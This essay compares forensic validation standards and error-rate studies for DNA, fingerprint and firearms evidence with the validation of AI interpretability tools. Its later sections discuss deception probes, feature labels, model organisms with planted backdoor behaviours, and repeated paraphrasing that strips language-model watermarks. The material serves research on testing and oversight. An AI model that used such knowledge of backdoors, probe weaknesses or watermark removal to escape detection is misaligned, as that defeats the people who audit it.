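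ASB 018 lists performance and user inputs as separate requirements, so a laboratory can measure errors using the true number of contributors, then change that number in another experiment and note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. New York wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice certain wrong results and rerun the software, but did not test whether analysts do so.

The amount of testing varied widely too. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to measure false positives and negatives, and New York used 40 in 2021. Maryland used one sample to see how much the ratio changed when the software ran again on the same data, and New York used eight. No report discussed whether the number of samples was large enough. All five reports tested accuracy by comparing the output with an expected ratio, and they used only one-person samples for this, although ASB 018 also considers simple two-person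 mixtures suitable.

The evidence in this study is narrow. Three of the reports predate the standard, and of the two laboratories that reported later, only Maryland's claims to comply with it, so the study cannot show that ASB 018 lowered anyone's practice. It does show that laboratories could meet the standard without changing what they already did, as Morrison and his co-authors had warned. All the reports concern the same product, whose developers supply a reporting template. The developers count 91 American laboratories that use the product, so Jin and colleagues expect about 100 such reports to exist, most of them not public. Two of the study's authors often testify in cases involving this kind of software.

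A permissive reading also shows only what the wording allows, and an accreditation assessor might be stricter. The team inferred some of the standard's goals from the *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018, 1st Ed., 2020*, issued by ASB's parent academy, AAFS, which warns that its factsheets do not interpret standards. Some limits on use may also be in documents the team did not examine. A 2018 draft of ASB 018 required laboratories to derive their interpretation protocols from internal validation, so a laboratory could have put its limits in those protocols and left them out of its report.

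There is also some evidence that the standard has changed practice. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, the Texas Department of Public Safety's Austin laboratory declared partial implementation in October 2023, when one of the unmet provisions concerned documentation, and full implementation in May 2025. These objections limit how far the findings extend to other laboratories, but they do not affect the main result, that a study can satisfy ASB 018 and still leave a reader unable to tell which samples the software handles reliably.

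### Why the drafters kept the wording loose

One public commenter made this criticism before publication, warning that laboratories could carry out studies that met the standard "but are wholly inadequate". ASB classed this as a "Non-actionable comment" because the commenter had given no specifics.

ASB saw no way to set one minimum sample size for every laboratory, because the right number depends on the test, the settings and the types of sample. In its example, a laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures just to decide that it will not interpret them, while one that plans to interpret them needs a large set. This is a good reason not to fix a single number, but the commenter had suggested that the standard could instead say how a laboratory must determine whether its number is sufficient. ASB's example is not a reason to reject that alternative.

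Commenters also wanted explicit tests of what happens when the analyst gets the number of contributors wrong. ASB rejected a request to specify runs with one or two extra contributors as "overly proscriptive", presumably meaning "prescriptive". In the next round, another commenter asked ASB to change "should" to "shall" so that laboratories would have to test a range of numbers, and ASB agreed. Under the published standard, studies "shall also consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A laboratory can still comply by doing almost nothing, because it only has to "consider" the effect.

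The OSAC draft, NIST's *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, required the people who design and evaluate validation studies to understand how to calculate and explain likelihood ratios. ASB weakened this requirement to a recommendation by changing "shall" to "should". When a commenter asked how anyone without that knowledge could be competent to do the work, ASB replied that its committee had discussed the matter and considered "should" appropriate.

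ASB may still tighten the standard. It began a revision in September 2025, and the scope announced by OSAC now includes "the development and verification of the protocol for use in casework". A requirement to base limits on test results would fit naturally there. But in late November 2026, ASB still listed the 2020 edition as the published one, and that month's list of documents open for comment at OSAC and the standards developing organizations did not include a draft of the revision.

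### How courts use compliance

In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania held a hearing on one of these programs and found that it complied with standards from ASB and from a working group on DNA methods. The court said that "this factor weighs in favor of admissibility", as quoted by Jin and colleagues. Compliance is one of several factors under *Daubert*, so it did not settle admissibility alone. But the court treated compliance as a property of the program, whereas the five reports show how much depends on each laboratory's own testing. Developers also claim compliance for their programs. Cybergenetics, which sells a rival program called TrueAllele, has published a paragraph-by-paragraph account of how its system complies with ASB 018.

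When a laboratory states the range over which it has validated its software, judges can apply that limit without settling every dispute about the statistics. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), federal courts excluded software results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories themselves had validated. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), the court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar analysis.

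Courts have also rejected a method that had a standard, though slowly. *Daubert* itself indirectly cited a standard for comparing voices that Morrison and colleagues consider vacuous. Ten years later, in 2003, a federal court in Texas ruled evidence from the method covered by that standard inadmissible. Morrison and colleagues know of no reported case since in which such evidence has survived a *Daubert* challenge.

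### Drafting a requirement that someone can check

Jin and colleagues recommend that drafters specify who must do the work, the minimum they must do, and any preliminary step that a later requirement depends on. Morrison and his co-authors propose a pass mark chosen in advance and judges who do not know the answers. The table applies both sets of recommendations to the weakest phrases in ASB 018.

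| Wording in ASB 018 | What was enough, as Jin and colleagues read it | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Studies "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Any part of the report deals with each one | The laboratory sets a pass mark for each before testing and reports whether the software met it |
| Studies "shall also consider" a wrong number of contributors | Any look at the effect on some aspect of the software's behaviour | The laboratory measures error rates using its own analysts' estimates |
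| The laboratory "shall perform sufficient studies" | Two samples that capture one source of variability | The laboratory gives the number of samples of each type and the error rate that this number can support |
| Samples represent "the range of actual casework samples" | A statement that the software suits its purpose in the laboratory | The laboratory first writes down which samples it intends to accept |

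A standard for interpretability could easily repeat these faults. Suppose that a committee wrote the following about sparse autoencoders: "The developer shall consider whether the label of each feature is accurate." A developer could comply by writing that its staff had considered the labels. A checkable version is longer:

> Before citing a feature as evidence, the developer shall write a rule for deciding whether a passage fits the feature's label and set two pass marks. A person who did not choose the label shall randomly draw 300 passages on which the feature's activation exceeds the level used in the assessment, and 300 on which the feature is inactive, all from the kind of transcript the assessment covers. Two raters who cannot see the activations shall judge each passage against the rule. The developer shall publish the rule, the pass marks and both raters' counts, and keep the passages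 for outside reviewers. If the feature misses either pass mark, the developer shall draw no conclusion from its label.

This could be applied to the "strategic manipulation" feature that Anthropic used to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. The rule would have to specify whether a passage fits when the model is only reading about manipulation, since Anthropic had to discard such cases. The developer might require at least 85 percent of the active passages, and at most 5 percent of the inactive ones, to fit the label. If the raters found that 270 of the 300 active passages (90 percent) and 9 of the 300 inactive ones (3 percent) fit, the label would pass. The 90 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

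The second pass mark stops a developer from getting a label through with a loose rule. If the rule counted any mention of planning as manipulation, nearly every active passage would fit it, but so would many inactive passages, and the label would fail.

In this version, the developer chooses its own pass marks, for the reason ASB gave about sample sizes. Tools differ, and nobody yet knows what a good feature can achieve. A developer could set its first pass mark at 50 percent, but it would have to publish it, and a regulator could decide how much to rely on a label that passed at that level. Once several developers had published results, the committee could add a minimum pass mark.

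A label that passes still describes only the text on which the feature is active. The label on Anthropic's "unsafe and risky code" feature might well have passed, yet strengthening the feature made the model refuse a task. A developer that claims a feature causes a behaviour would therefore have to meet a separate requirement to intervene on the feature and report what changed.

Jin and colleagues also want standards bodies to draft standards with people who will attack them, such as defence lawyers. ASB makes this harder because, according to its comment form, it cannot consider a comment without a specific proposed resolution. An interpretability committee could omit that rule and ask outside researchers to submit the most worthless study that would still comply with its draft standard. If a worthless study did comply, the committee would be responsible for finding better wording.

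## Validation studies and error rates

A developer that promises to publish an error rate for a probe or a feature label needs to run an experiment that can measure it. Forensic scientists disagree sharply about how to design such experiments and how to count the results. Much of the argument goes back to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The report covered DNA analysis as well as pattern methods such as fingerprint and firearms comparison.

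### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST distinguished a method's foundational validity from its validity as applied in a single case. Foundational validity requires studies showing that one examiner gets the same result twice, that different examiners agree, and that their answers are right, all at measured rates that suit the intended use. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in the case was capable of using the method and used it properly. These requirements correspond to two clauses in the federal rule on expert testimony, which requires reliable methods and also requires that the expert "has reliably applied" them.

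The reliability of a forensic result depends on both the method and how people apply it. DNA analysis is a sound method for a sample from one person, but PCAST thought human failures, such as swapped tubes, might be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. A bite-mark examiner may carefully follow every step of a method that does not work.

Foundational validity is harder to establish when a method depends on judgement. Researchers can test each rule of a method that follows fixed rules, but when an examiner decides in their head what counts as enough agreement, researchers can only treat the examiner as a black box. They give many examiners many pairs of samples whose true sources the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. PCAST wanted these samples to resemble real casework in quality and variety. It also wanted the analysis fixed in advance, the data open to other scientists,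 organizers with no stake in the outcome, and more than one study by separate groups.

PCAST accepted no substitute for validation studies. It observed that training, certification, accreditation and codes of ethics cannot establish that a method works, because pseudosciences have them too. Casework could not establish this either. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million identifications because the FBI knew of only one mistake in 11 years, but this assumed that every mistake had been discovered. Skene (2018), in *Up to the Courts*, recounts a cruder version of this argument from 2008, when a firearms examiner told Judge Jed Rakoff that his error rate was zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted."

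AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a developer runs a deception probe on a million real conversations and never learns of a case it missed, that is no evidence that the probe rarely misses deception, because nobody knows which conversations were deceptive.

### What the fingerprint studies found

Bradford Ulery and three colleagues published the best-known black-box study in 2011. They tested 169 examiners on pairs of fingerprints drawn from a set of 744. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1 percent of the pairs that came from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the pairs that came from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that an independent second examiner would catch most such errors.

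The examiners were less consistent than one might expect from these figures. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of them after about seven months on pairs they had already judged. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. Most changed answers became inconclusive, so examiners seldom switched between identification and exclusion.

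A later study in Miami-Dade found a false positive rate of 3.0 percent, although no false matches remained in the part of the study where a second examiner checked the first one's decision. PCAST calculated that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study's data and 1 in 18 based on the second's. PCAST judged fingerprint comparison foundationally valid based on these two studies, but with more errors than jurors expect. Mock jurors in one experiment had guessed about one false match in 5.5 million.

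The 0.1 percent figure means that examiners wrongly declared a match for one in every 1,000 pairs from different people. A history of the 2011 study, published by the Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, incorrectly explains it as one wrong answer in every 1,000 declared matches. The two rates can differ greatly, as the newest large study shows.

Hicklin and colleagues (2025) tested fingerprint examiners on prints that a search of the FBI's fingerprint database had returned as possible matches. This matters because a search of a huge database turns up strangers whose prints look alike. The 156 examiners took the test in 2022, according to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. Each was assigned 100 pairs of prints, 80 of them from different people. The examiners declared a match for 0.2 percent of the different-source pairs and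 62.6 percent of the same-source pairs.

In 1,000 comparisons, 200 of them pairs from the same person, examiners would make about 1.6 false matches (0.2 percent of the other 800) and 125 true ones (62.6 percent of the 200). About 1.3 percent of their matches, or one in 79, would therefore be wrong. If half the pairs had come from the same person, 0.3 percent of matches would be wrong. A juror cannot tell from a study's error rate alone how likely a particular match is to be wrong, because that also depends on how often the police bring in the right suspect.

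### What the firearms studies found

PCAST was less satisfied with firearms examination. It found only one properly designed study, which the Ames Laboratory had carried out for the Defense Department in 2014, and it wanted at least two. Many older studies used closed sets, in which the gun that fired each questioned bullet was always among the candidates, so examiners could pick the nearest candidate or work by elimination. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) wrote that closed sets had understated false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold.

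The FBI Laboratory then ran a larger study with an open set, in which some questioned bullets had no match. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 volunteers on 8,640 comparisons, half of them bullets and half cartridge cases. To make the task hard, the researchers used steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns with parts made one after another on the same production line, which can leave similar marks.

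| Study | Examiners | Comparisons | False positives, all answers | False positives, inconclusives removed | False negatives, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames Laboratory, cartridge cases | 218 | 3,270 | 0.94% | 1.5% | 0.37% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 173 | 4,320 | 0.70% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 173 | 4,320 | 0.92% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The Ames figures for all answers are estimates from a statistical model, and the other figures are simple proportions. Most of the smaller open-set studies that Monson and colleagues list found lower error rates. In one, 74 examiners made 7,420 bullet comparisons with a false positive rate of 0.08 percent.

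It is hard to say whether examiners do better or worse than this in real cases. The difficult ammunition and the instruction not to use a laboratory's usual checks probably raised the error rates. But the examiners were volunteers who knew they were in a study, which probably lowered the rates. The FBI team suggests that its rates may be an upper bound for casework, while PCAST had warned that people who know they are being tested perform better than usual. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

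Firearms examination now has the second study that PCAST asked for. The FBI arguably has a stake in the outcome because its own examiners testify in court, but it barred them from taking part, and PCAST had called the FBI's fingerprint study "an excellent example". The requirement of two studies was somewhat arbitrary. Skene describes validity as building up over many studies, with no fixed point at which a method becomes valid, and *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) takes a similar view of fingerprints. This is more accurate than a two-study threshold, but a judge still has to decide whether to admit the evidence.

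### How to count inconclusive answers

Two of the table's columns count the same wrong answers but divide them by different totals. Suppose examiners compare 200 pairs from different guns. They wrongly declare 10 matches, correctly exclude 90 pairs and call the other 100 inconclusive. The false positive rate is 10 / 200 = 5 percent if inconclusives stay in the denominator and 10 / 100 = 10 percent if they don't. If each inconclusive answer counts as an error, the error rate is 110 / 200 = 55 percent.

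PCAST wanted juries to hear the error rate among conclusive examinations, because the evidence used against a defendant usually comes from one. It gave the extreme case of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Reporting a 1 percent error rate for this method would be absurd, since every conclusion it reached was wrong.

Monson and colleagues included inconclusives in the denominator of the error rate but did not count them as errors. They argue that some bullets carry too few marks to support any conclusion, and that examiners are right to say so. An inconclusive answer also makes no claim about the source, so it cannot be false. They add that inconclusive answers protect suspects from bad identifications.

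In their data, the false-match rate depends heavily on whether inconclusive results are counted. Of 2,842 usable comparisons of bullets from different guns, 20 ended in a false match, 961 in a correct exclusion and 1,861 in some kind of inconclusive. The rate is 0.7 percent (20 / 2,842) with the inconclusives included and 2.0 percent (20 / 981) without them. About 65 percent of the different-source pairs were inconclusive, against 20 percent of the same-source pairs, partly because some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun on the basis of fine marks alone. That policy applied to 7 percent of the participants.

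Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first is the chance that a bullet from an unrelated gun gets matched to the suspect's gun. The second is the chance that an examiner who reaches a conclusion about such a bullet gets it wrong. The first figure assumes that examiners say "inconclusive" as readily at work as they do in a study. If examiners in the study had called one in 50 of those 1,861 inconclusives a match, there would have been 57 false matches, and the first figure would have risen from 0.7 to 2.0 percent. This is a good reason to publish all the counts, so that readers can calculate the rates themselves.

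### The objection that error rates are the wrong summary

Some forensic scientists think the dispute starts from a mistake. In *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017) argue that an examiner should never declare that two samples share a source, because that conclusion depends on all the other evidence in the case, which is for the jury to weigh. They say the examiner should instead report a likelihood ratio, as DNA mixture software does.

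On this view, there are no errors for an error rate to count. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of sunshine is not "wrong" if it rains, but her forecasts are badly calibrated if it rains on half the days she gives that chance. Evett and colleagues want forensic scientists tested for calibration on samples with known sources. Likelihood ratios should be large when the samples share a source and small when they don't. They also object to treating experts as black boxes, because experts should be able to explain their opinions. They doubt that making a method "objective" removes judgement from it, because whoever writes the procedure or the software has already made the judgements.

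Morrison, Kaye and colleagues (2017) argue in *A comment on the PCAST report* that most measurements vary continuously, so a method that first sorts them into "match" and "non-match" loses information. A pair that barely passes the threshold gets the same answer and the same error rate as a pair that passes it easily.

PCAST's addendum predates Evett's paper, but it discusses likelihood ratios. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA program TrueAllele, had told the panel that testing was unnecessary because his program's likelihood ratios could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. PCAST was unpersuaded because, although the mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, each program makes assumptions about DNA profiles, and errors in those assumptions lead to errors in the results. John Buckleton, a developer of the rival program STRmix and one of Evett's co-authors, agreed that such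 software needs testing.

Both camps therefore agree on collecting samples with known answers and trying the method on them, which is the expensive part. They disagree about how to score the results, and the FBI's bullet data show why Evett's side has the better case. The last column is the share of same-source pairs that received each answer divided by the share of different-source pairs that received it.

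| Examiner's answer | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.7% | 109 |
| Inconclusive, some agreement in fine marks | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 |
| Inconclusive, fine marks unclear | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement in fine marks | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 |
| Elimination | 2.9% | 33.8% | 0.09 |

Each conclusion an examiner can report has its own weight as evidence, so there is no need to decide here whether an inconclusive is an error. An inconclusive with some disagreement is nearly as strong a sign of different guns as an elimination. If jurors take "inconclusive" to mean that the test showed nothing, a defendant could lose the benefit of that evidence. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) also uses black-box data to measure the strength of firearms evidence.

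These ratios are still averages over many examiners and one set of guns. They also rest on the same 20 false matches as the error rate, so they are no more certain than it is.

Likelihood ratios would suit probes well. With enough transcripts known to be deceptive or honest, a developer could report how much more common a given score is in deceptive transcripts than in honest ones, instead of setting a threshold for flagging. The developer would also have to report how many transcripts the ratio is based on, since very high scores are rare.

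### What zero errors can show

A study that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a method makes no errors in n trials, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is 26 percent for n = 10, 3 percent for n = 100, and about 1 percent for n = 300. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same limit when n is more than about 30. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error.

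The formula requires the trials to be independent, and AI researchers can easily violate this without noticing. Suppose a team wants to know how often a deception probe flags honest text. The team writes 30 templates, such as "Tell [customer] truthfully that [product] is out of stock", and fills each one with 100 combinations of names and goods. The probe flags none of the 3,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be 0.1 percent.

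But the probe probably responds to the wording of the template much more than to the customer's name, so if it handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 99 correctly too. In the extreme case where every version of a template gets the same result, the team has effectively run only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5 percent, almost 100 times higher.

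Real cases lie somewhere between. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 3,000 prompts are worth about 275 independent ones and the limit is about 1.1 percent. The team cannot estimate ρ from a test with no errors, because all the results are the same, so the cautious choice is to count templates rather than prompts. Even then, no formula accounts for the kinds of text the team did not think to include in its 30 templates.

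Error rates vary between forensic examiners, so the comparisons in a study are not independent. In the FBI study, about 80 percent of participants made no errors on bullets, while the worst wrongly matched 4 of 18 different-source pairs. Treating all 2,842 comparisons as independent would give an interval of about 0.4 to 1.1 percent for the false-positive rate. Monson and colleagues let each examiner have a separate error rate and got a wider interval of 0.3 to 1.4 percent.

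Anthropic's check on its activation verbalizer in April 2026 raises the same issue. The tool flagged seven turns from 465 real coding sessions, or 0.3 percent of turns, but turns in one session are not independent because they share a user, a task and a history. If the seven came from different sessions, the tool raised a false alarm in 1.5 percent of sessions.

### AI watermark detection as forensic evidence

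Tamim and Khan's July 2026 study, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, shows several of these problems at once. They asked whether the hidden watermarks that some language models put in their text would be good enough for a court. A watermark detector is an AI measurement that people may want to use as evidence, though it is not an interpretability tool because it reads a model's output.

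KGW, the first of the three methods tested, uses each token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list for the next one, and nudges the model towards green tokens. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds chance. Unigram keeps one fixed green list. The third method is an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text, whose detector can also return "uncertain".

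Tamim and Khan generated 30 watermarked texts with each of three methods, KGW, Unigram and SynthID. Before the texts were altered, the detectors missed the watermark in 21 of the KGW texts, 25 of the Unigram texts and 24 of the SynthID texts. A small language model then paraphrased the texts repeatedly. When the detector had found the original watermark, paraphrasing removed it in 100 of 100 attempts for KGW, 41 of 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID. Tamim and Khan concluded that none of the three methods, as configured, met the standard courts require, and that each satisfied only two of the five *Daubert* factors.

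The removal figures are much less certain than they look, because all 100 KGW attempts started from the nine texts that the detector had caught, and the 41 Unigram attempts started from five. If the 100 KGW attempts had been independent, at most 3 percent of KGW watermarks would survive paraphrasing. With nine independent trials, as many as 28 percent could survive, and with Unigram's five, as many as 45 percent. The conclusion that paraphrasing usually defeats these watermarks is probably still right, since an earlier and broader study that Tamim and Khan cite found that one paraphrase by ChatGPT cut detection to below 30 percent for every method it tested.

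The dispute over how to count inconclusive results also applies to SynthID. All 24 texts it missed fell in the detector's "uncertain" band, and the researchers counted them as errors, which gives a false negative rate of 80 percent. Under PCAST's rule, which counts only conclusive results, the detector made no errors in six trials, and the upper limit on its error rate is 39 percent. These figures are useful mainly when reported together.

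The texts were also only 50 tokens long, which makes detection difficult. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of that length has about 25 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The KGW detector required a count four standard deviations above chance, so at least 40 of the 50 tokens, or 80 percent, had to be green. In a text of 200 tokens, 129 would be enough, or about 65 percent. The study shows that these detectors fail on short passages but provides little evidence about how they perform on essays.

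SynthID's detector also flagged 10 of 184 unwatermarked control texts (5.4 percent). Tamim and Khan treat these as human writing falsely attributed to a machine. But the controls were human texts that a language model had paraphrased, so they are weaker evidence of how often the detector flags text people wrote themselves.

The study acknowledges a flaw in its scoring system, which awards up to 60 points across 12 criteria and adds three compulsory conditions. Unigram scored 40 and met all three conditions, so it was rated "conditionally forensic ready" even though it missed 83 percent of its own watermarks. One condition requires error rates to be documented but sets no maximum. The DNA software standard similarly lets laboratories "consider" a problem without solving it.

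### Foundation reviews and reference materials

Reaching a conclusion about a method requires assessing the individual studies together. PCAST recommended that NIST continually evaluate forensic methods, and NIST's scientific foundation reviews partly fulfill that recommendation. For each review, NIST staff and outside experts collect the published research on a method and assess which claims about the method it supports. They do not run new black-box studies or approve laboratories.

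The review of bite marks, completed in 2023, found no support for the field's three main premises: that human front teeth are unique, that skin records them faithfully, and that examiners can read the result. The draft review of DNA mixtures, published in 2021, found too little public data for an outsider to judge how reliable the methods were. Most of the laboratories' validation reports were unpublished, so there might have been evidence that outsiders could not use.

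NIST also sells reference materials, which laboratories use to check their own work. For DNA profiling, these are small samples of human DNA with a certificate listing the variants at each location that laboratories test. A laboratory runs a sample through its usual procedure and compares the result with the certificate. If they differ, something is wrong with the chemicals, the equipment or the technique. A correct result shows that the laboratory can read a clean sample from a known person, but not how well an analyst interprets a degraded mixture from a door handle, unless the reference material includes samples like that.

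A foundation review would be the easiest of these to copy for interpretability. A neutral body could take one claim, such as "linear probes can detect deception in language models", and report how well published experiments support it. This review would probably face the same obstacle as the DNA review, because much of the evidence comes from models whose internals only their developers can examine. Reference materials would be harder to copy. Researchers have three kinds of test object with partly known answers, but each leaves something out.

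### Models with planted behaviours

The closest thing to a reference sample is a model organism, an AI model that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour. They might train a model to insert a security flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, then check whether a tool detects this behaviour. They also need a control model trained the same way but without the flaw, because otherwise a tool that flags every model would get a perfect score. Teams also use planted behaviours in auditing games, which test the auditors as much as the tool.

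Suppose researchers build 20 pairs of models, each with one altered model and one control, and the tool flags 18 of the altered models and one of the controls. Its measured sensitivity is 90 percent and its measured false positive rate is 5 percent. With so few models, the true sensitivity could be as low as 72 percent and the true false positive rate as high as 22 percent. Running thousands of prompts on each model would not reduce this uncertainty much, because it comes mainly from the small number of models.

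The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If one real model in 100 had such a behaviour, the odds before the test would be 99 to 1 against, and a flagged model would have it with a probability of 18 / (18 + 99), or about 15 percent. So if the behaviour is rare, most flags from even a fairly good tool would be false alarms, and a flag would be a reason to investigate further.

Detecting a planted behaviour shows that a tool can find that kind of behaviour when someone has trained it in, but not that it would find the behaviour if it arose during ordinary training. A few hours of narrow training may leave a strong, simple trace in the activations, whereas a tendency that developed over months may be spread across many features. Testing a tool only on planted behaviours is like testing fingerprint examiners only on clear prints. Researchers also know what the model does but not how it represents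 that behaviour, so a probe that seems to detect the planted flaw may be responding to the company's name in the prompt.

### Small networks with known circuits

Researchers know the mechanism of some networks. They can write a short program, such as one that checks whether brackets are balanced, and translate it directly into a network's weights. They can also train a network so small that they can work out each step by hand. The parts of a network that carry out the computation are called its circuit.

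Researchers can use networks built from known programs to test claims about causes. If a circuit uses three of a network's 12 components, they can check whether activation patching identifies those three. If it identifies those three and one other, it has missed nothing but has made one false identification among the nine components that do not matter. Researchers can also check whether a sparse autoencoder's features correspond to the variables in the original program.

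Failure on a network translated from a program is serious, because the method has failed under easy conditions. Success is weaker evidence, because a translated program keeps each variable in its own place, while a large model may use the same activations for many concepts at once. No one has written down the true circuit for deception in a large language model, so researchers cannot check whether a method that works on brackets also works on deception.

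### Random networks and shuffled labels

A null baseline is a test in which there is nothing to find. It measures how good a tool's results look when they are meaningless, and it requires very few resources.

A team can make a baseline by shuffling the labels. Suppose it trains a probe on 200 transcripts, half marked deceptive and half honest, each represented by 4,000 activations. With more activations than transcripts, a probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the team assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the training transcripts is therefore no evidence that the probe detects deception. On new transcripts, a probe trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time. If it does much better over repeated shuffles, the test is faulty, perhaps because related transcripts appear in both the training set and the test set and received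 the same shuffled label.

The other way is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. If a deception probe is right 90 percent of the time on the real model and 85 percent on the random one, most of its success comes from differences in vocabulary between the two sets of transcripts. The same check applies to an autoencoder's labels. If people find convincing names for features from a random network as often as for features from the real one, finding such names is no evidence that the model uses those concepts.

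If a tool fails to beat a null baseline, there is no evidence that it measures anything the model learned. But a tool can beat both baselines and still measure the wrong concept. For example, Anthropic's probe for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 might instead respond to talk of simulations, and it would still easily outperform a random network.

### Checking the recipe or the instrument

A public body could keep a collection of all three kinds of test object, with a certificate for each. These would be better than vials of DNA in some ways, because copies of a file are identical, never run out, and could be used by a laboratory on another continent the same day. The main risk is that developers would adjust their tools until the tools passed, so the body would have to keep some models secret and replace the ones it had released.

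Even with better files, probes would differ from DNA tests because a probe trained on one model does not work on another. A DNA laboratory runs the reference sample and the crime sample through the same machine with the same chemicals, but activations in different models have different meanings and often different lengths. A developer that tests its method on a public reference model therefore has to build a new probe for it. Success shows that the developer's recipe can produce a good probe, but not whether the probe in its own safety assessment is good.

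To test that probe, the developer would have to plant a behaviour in a copy of its own model, then run the probe with the same threshold on the altered copy and on a control. This test is imperfect because the extra training changes the activations the probe reads, but it would give the developer an error rate for the probe and threshold it used, on a model close to the one it released. Outsiders cannot obtain that model, so the developer would have to run the test itself or give an outside team access to the weights. The first option conflicts with PCAST's condition that the people in charge of a validation study have no stake in its outcome.

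## Proficiency tests, blind tests and comparisons between laboratories

A validation study cannot show whether a particular laboratory labels its blood samples correctly, so accredited laboratories also have to take proficiency tests. Commercial vendors prepare most of these tests.

### How a proficiency test is made and scored

Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) sells tests in forensic biology. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* describes each test as a mock case with four items: a reference sample from the victim, another from the suspect, and two questioned samples from the imaginary crime. The laboratory reports a DNA profile for each item, then says whether each person could have contributed to each questioned sample, answering yes, no, inconclusive or no interpretation. CTS does not ask for statistics. It publishes an expected answer, which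 is the consensus of the laboratories that tried the samples before distribution and of at least ten participants.

Passing a proficiency test that is graded against the consensus shows that a laboratory reached the same answers as its peers. It doesn't show that the method is sound, because laboratories that share a fault will agree. If every laboratory used software that mistook a common artefact for a third person's DNA, they would all report a third person, the consensus would include that person, and they would all pass. A failure doesn't show that the method is unsound either, since a laboratory can fail by swapping two tubes.

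Four comparisons are also too few to measure a laboratory's error rate. Pooling the answers of many laboratories, as NIST did in its draft review of DNA mixtures, produces a rate, but that rate applies only to the samples the vendor chose and to people who knew they were being tested.

### Easy tests that everyone knows are tests

Fingerprint proficiency tests seem to be easier than casework. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Kelley and Pan) found that one test contained high-quality prints and that examiners considered it relatively easy. The test still had some value, because experienced examiners did better on it than inexperienced ones. *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?* (Kelley, Gardner and colleagues, 2020) concluded that such testing was "not especially challenging". The items that examiners thought most like casework were also the hardest and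 had the poorest prints, so a vendor that omits poor prints fails to test examiners on the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

Examiners may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a 1977 national study, laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on tests disguised as ordinary submissions than on declared tests. Instruments have improved in the almost 50 years since, but there is little reason to expect better instruments to change how people behave when they are watched.

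Blind tests remain rare. In a 2014 survey reported by CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics, 98 percent of laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test, but only 10 percent ran blind ones, a share that had not changed in a decade. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) still described adoption as slow.

### Houston's blind programme

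The best-documented blind testing programme is at the Houston Forensic Science Center. A local government corporation independent of the police runs the Center, which opened in 2014 and took over the work of the police laboratory whose failures the 2009 committee had cited. Since September 2015, the Center's quality division, which does no casework, has slipped invented cases in with real ones.

Hundl and colleagues describe how the staff do this. The staff take a suspect's name from an online fake-name generator, choose a real street address in Houston, and obtain a genuine police case number. For a drunk-driving case, they buy blood with a certified alcohol content, remove the vendor's label, and put the tubes in the kit that police officers use. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers have their prints registered in the local database under aliases. Some of the guns and drugs are evidence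 that the police were about to destroy. Several officers let the quality division submit requests in their names, and the division then warns the officer in case an analyst phones with a question.

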